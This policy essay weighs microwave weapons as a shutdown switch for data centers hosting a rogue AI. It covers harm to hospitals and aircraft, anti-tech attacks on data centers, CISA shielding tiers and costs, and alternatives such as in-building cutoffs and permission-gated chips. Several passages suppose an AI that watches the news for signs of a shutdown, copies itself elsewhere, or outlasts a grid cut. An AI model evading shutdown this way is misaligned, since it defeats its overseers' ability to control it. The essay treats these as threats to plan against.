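Police cannot enter a data center in a hostile country, and gas companies there will not obey orders to cut off its fuel. The alternatives to microwaves are therefore bombs and cyberattacks rather than the power switch. A bomb has the advantage of leaving damage that satellites can photograph.

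### What else the beam would reach

Shielding around the target increases the danger to everything nearby. A server behind 20 dB of shielding receives the same field as an unshielded device ten times as far from the source, if the beam reaches that device unobstructed. If the crew raised the power to overcome better shielding, the field would rise by the same factor for unshielded neighbors.

Medical equipment is a particular worry because a one-minute crash that would be harmless in an office computer could hurt a patient on a ventilator. The usual international standard requires medical equipment to tolerate general radio fields of 3 V/m in hospitals and 10 V/m in homes, which is no tougher than the tests for office and factory equipment. Those levels allow for broadcast transmitters and radios at a reasonable distance, but not for a weapon. In the ambulance case, an ordinary radio was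 enough to shut down a defibrillator.

CISA's highest level of protection is for systems that can be down for only a few seconds. CISA suggests it may suit medical life support, time-critical air traffic control and the controls of nuclear power plants. This is only advice, so a planner could not assume that the local hospital had followed it.

Emergency services and aircraft depend on radio receivers, which a much weaker signal can disturb. Police, fire and ambulance crews might lose contact with their dispatchers while the beam was on, when they needed to clear the area. Aviation regulators require an airliner's critical systems to withstand the strong fields near radars and broadcast towers, so those systems are better protected than a laptop. But interference could still keep an aircraft's receivers from picking up the signals that guide it to a runway, even if it damaged nothing.

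A government could reduce these risks by closing the airspace, moving patients and asking people with pacemakers to leave. Each precaution takes time, and together they would be hard to hide from an AI that reads the news or monitors the emergency services.

Some of the harm would come from losing the data center. The Gulf strikes disrupted banks because the banks had rented space on the same computers, and a shared site could also hold a hospital's records or an ambulance dispatch system. A power cut would interrupt these services too, but only until the power returned. Vermeer asks whether a nuclear pulse would hurt people more than the AI. A planner should ask the same about microwaves, even though they would do far less harm.

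### Sabotage and anti-technology extremism

Some people outside government also want to stop data centers. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* describes two cases from April 2026. Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man with using a Molotov cocktail to attack the home of an AI company's chief executive. According to the indictment, he carried a document that advocated violence against AI executives and investors. Days earlier, 13 bullets had struck the home of a city-county councilor in Indianapolis who had supported a data center, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". No court had settled either case when the project wrote about them.

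*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that intruders left graffiti calling on people to burn data centers. *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Dutch police seized break-in tools. The attackers in these cases relied on fire, guns and vandalism, and the means for these are much easier to obtain than a microwave weapon.

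The threat is real, but its size is uncertain. The Counter Extremism Project cites a study by the Soufan Center, a security research group, that found hundreds of threatening posts online, though these were a small fraction of the discussion. It also cites an April 2026 analysis in CTC Sentinel, a journal from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, that finds no single ideology behind the anger. People across the political spectrum object to AI because they fear for their jobs, privacy or water supply. The analysis offers a theory of how violence might develop but does not predict how often it will happen.

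Police had begun to watch for anti-tech extremism before the April attacks. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where police and federal agencies share intelligence. A Philadelphia fusion center wrote in late 2025 that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The phrase describes an interest, not a plan or the means to carry one out.

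The same bulletin shows how easily such monitoring can spread to lawful critics. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that police scanned social media for posts opposing data centers. Most opponents worry about electricity prices, noise and land, and have every right to say so. The Counter Extremism Project warns that treating them as extremists could convince some that peaceful protest is useless and make the few dangerous people harder to find. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) cites experts who say the industry can create a sense of desperation by presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive.

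Before a government could trust a microwave off switch, it would have to test the weapon on AI servers and record which ones failed and how. Those records would be very useful to saboteurs, so the government would keep them secret. Legislators and outside scientists would then have little chance to check whether the switch worked.

### Calls for hardening

The attacks and threats have strengthened the case for protecting data centers. The American Security Project cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, a vendor reports "an incredible uptick" in questions about security services, and some sites have robot guard dogs. Witnesses told a House subcommittee that the federal government should do more.

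US policy on electromagnetic protection predates the AI boom. HDIAC's *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*, from a Defense Department information center, describes a March 2019 executive order that required agencies to identify the infrastructure most at risk from an electromagnetic pulse, study the effects and strengthen protection. CISA's guidelines, from February 2019, sort protection into four levels by how long an owner can tolerate an outage.

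The two lower levels rely mostly on surge protectors, backup power and spare equipment. The third allows outages of only minutes. It uses IEC standards, which cover both nuclear pulses and intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI), and calls for at least 30 dB of shielding. The fourth allows outages of only seconds, uses the US military standard MIL-STD-188-125-1, and calls for at least 80 dB. Both upper levels include regular checks because shielding can deteriorate. CISA thinks that few owners need the fourth level. Builders can add shielding during renovation or new construction, according to the WBDG.

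CISA puts the cost of the third level at far less than 1% of the system's cost for many sites, and the fourth at 1% to 5% for a new system. For a $16 billion data center, the price of one planned in Michigan, the fourth level would come to

$16 billion × 0.01 = $160 million

at the low end and $800 million at the high end. These percentages may be optimistic. The guidelines' main authors were George Baker, who led the Pentagon's work on such standards, and William Radasky, whose company advises on electromagnetic protection. They also wrote before anyone was building AI campuses of this size. But even a cost several times higher than the estimate for the third level would be bearable for a company that spends billions on chips.

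None of this is mandatory for commercial operators. The Heritage analysts want Congress to add electromagnetic protection to the law on federal data centers. The American Security Project wants the government to make AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector and set minimum security standards for them. It argues that without that status, no agency is clearly responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

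*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the newest federal draft. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and its cooling to a related project, so it does not settle whether data centers should be shielded. Tomlinson also wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which treats capable foreign governments and insiders as the main threats. A designer planning for those threats has good reason to consider shielding.

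### Protection against enemies is protection against the switch

A metal enclosure blocks microwaves no matter who sends them. According to CISA, a properly designed barrier that also protects every cable entering it keeps the equipment behind it safe from a wide range of outside fields, including those from nuclear weapons and intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI). If the government persuades data center owners to build such barriers, it loses most of its own chance to stop their computers with microwaves.

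Resilience in general has the same effect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND study (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient so that the country can get through the arrival of very advanced AI without disaster. Spare sites and backup copies would help ordinary services survive an attack, but they would also help a rogue AI survive a shutdown attempt. The 30 days of fuel that CISA recommends would let the AI keep running after its grid connection is cut.

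If a government asked owners to leave their data centers unshielded so that it could attack them in an emergency, its enemies could exploit the same weakness. The risk would outweigh the benefit, because foreign forces have already attacked data centers, while nobody has publicly identified a rogue AI that only microwaves could have stopped.

The government could avoid most of this conflict by putting the off switch inside the barrier instead of using microwaves. A shielded hall still needs electricity, so officials could make approval of a hardened data center conditional on its operator having a tested way to turn off the grid supply, generators and batteries. Another option is to use chips that need regular permission to keep running, which could be shut down behind any amount of metal as long as the permission came over a cable.

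Some protection even makes a shutdown easier. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Tighter security makes it harder for a thief to take a model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere, which leaves fewer places to shut down.
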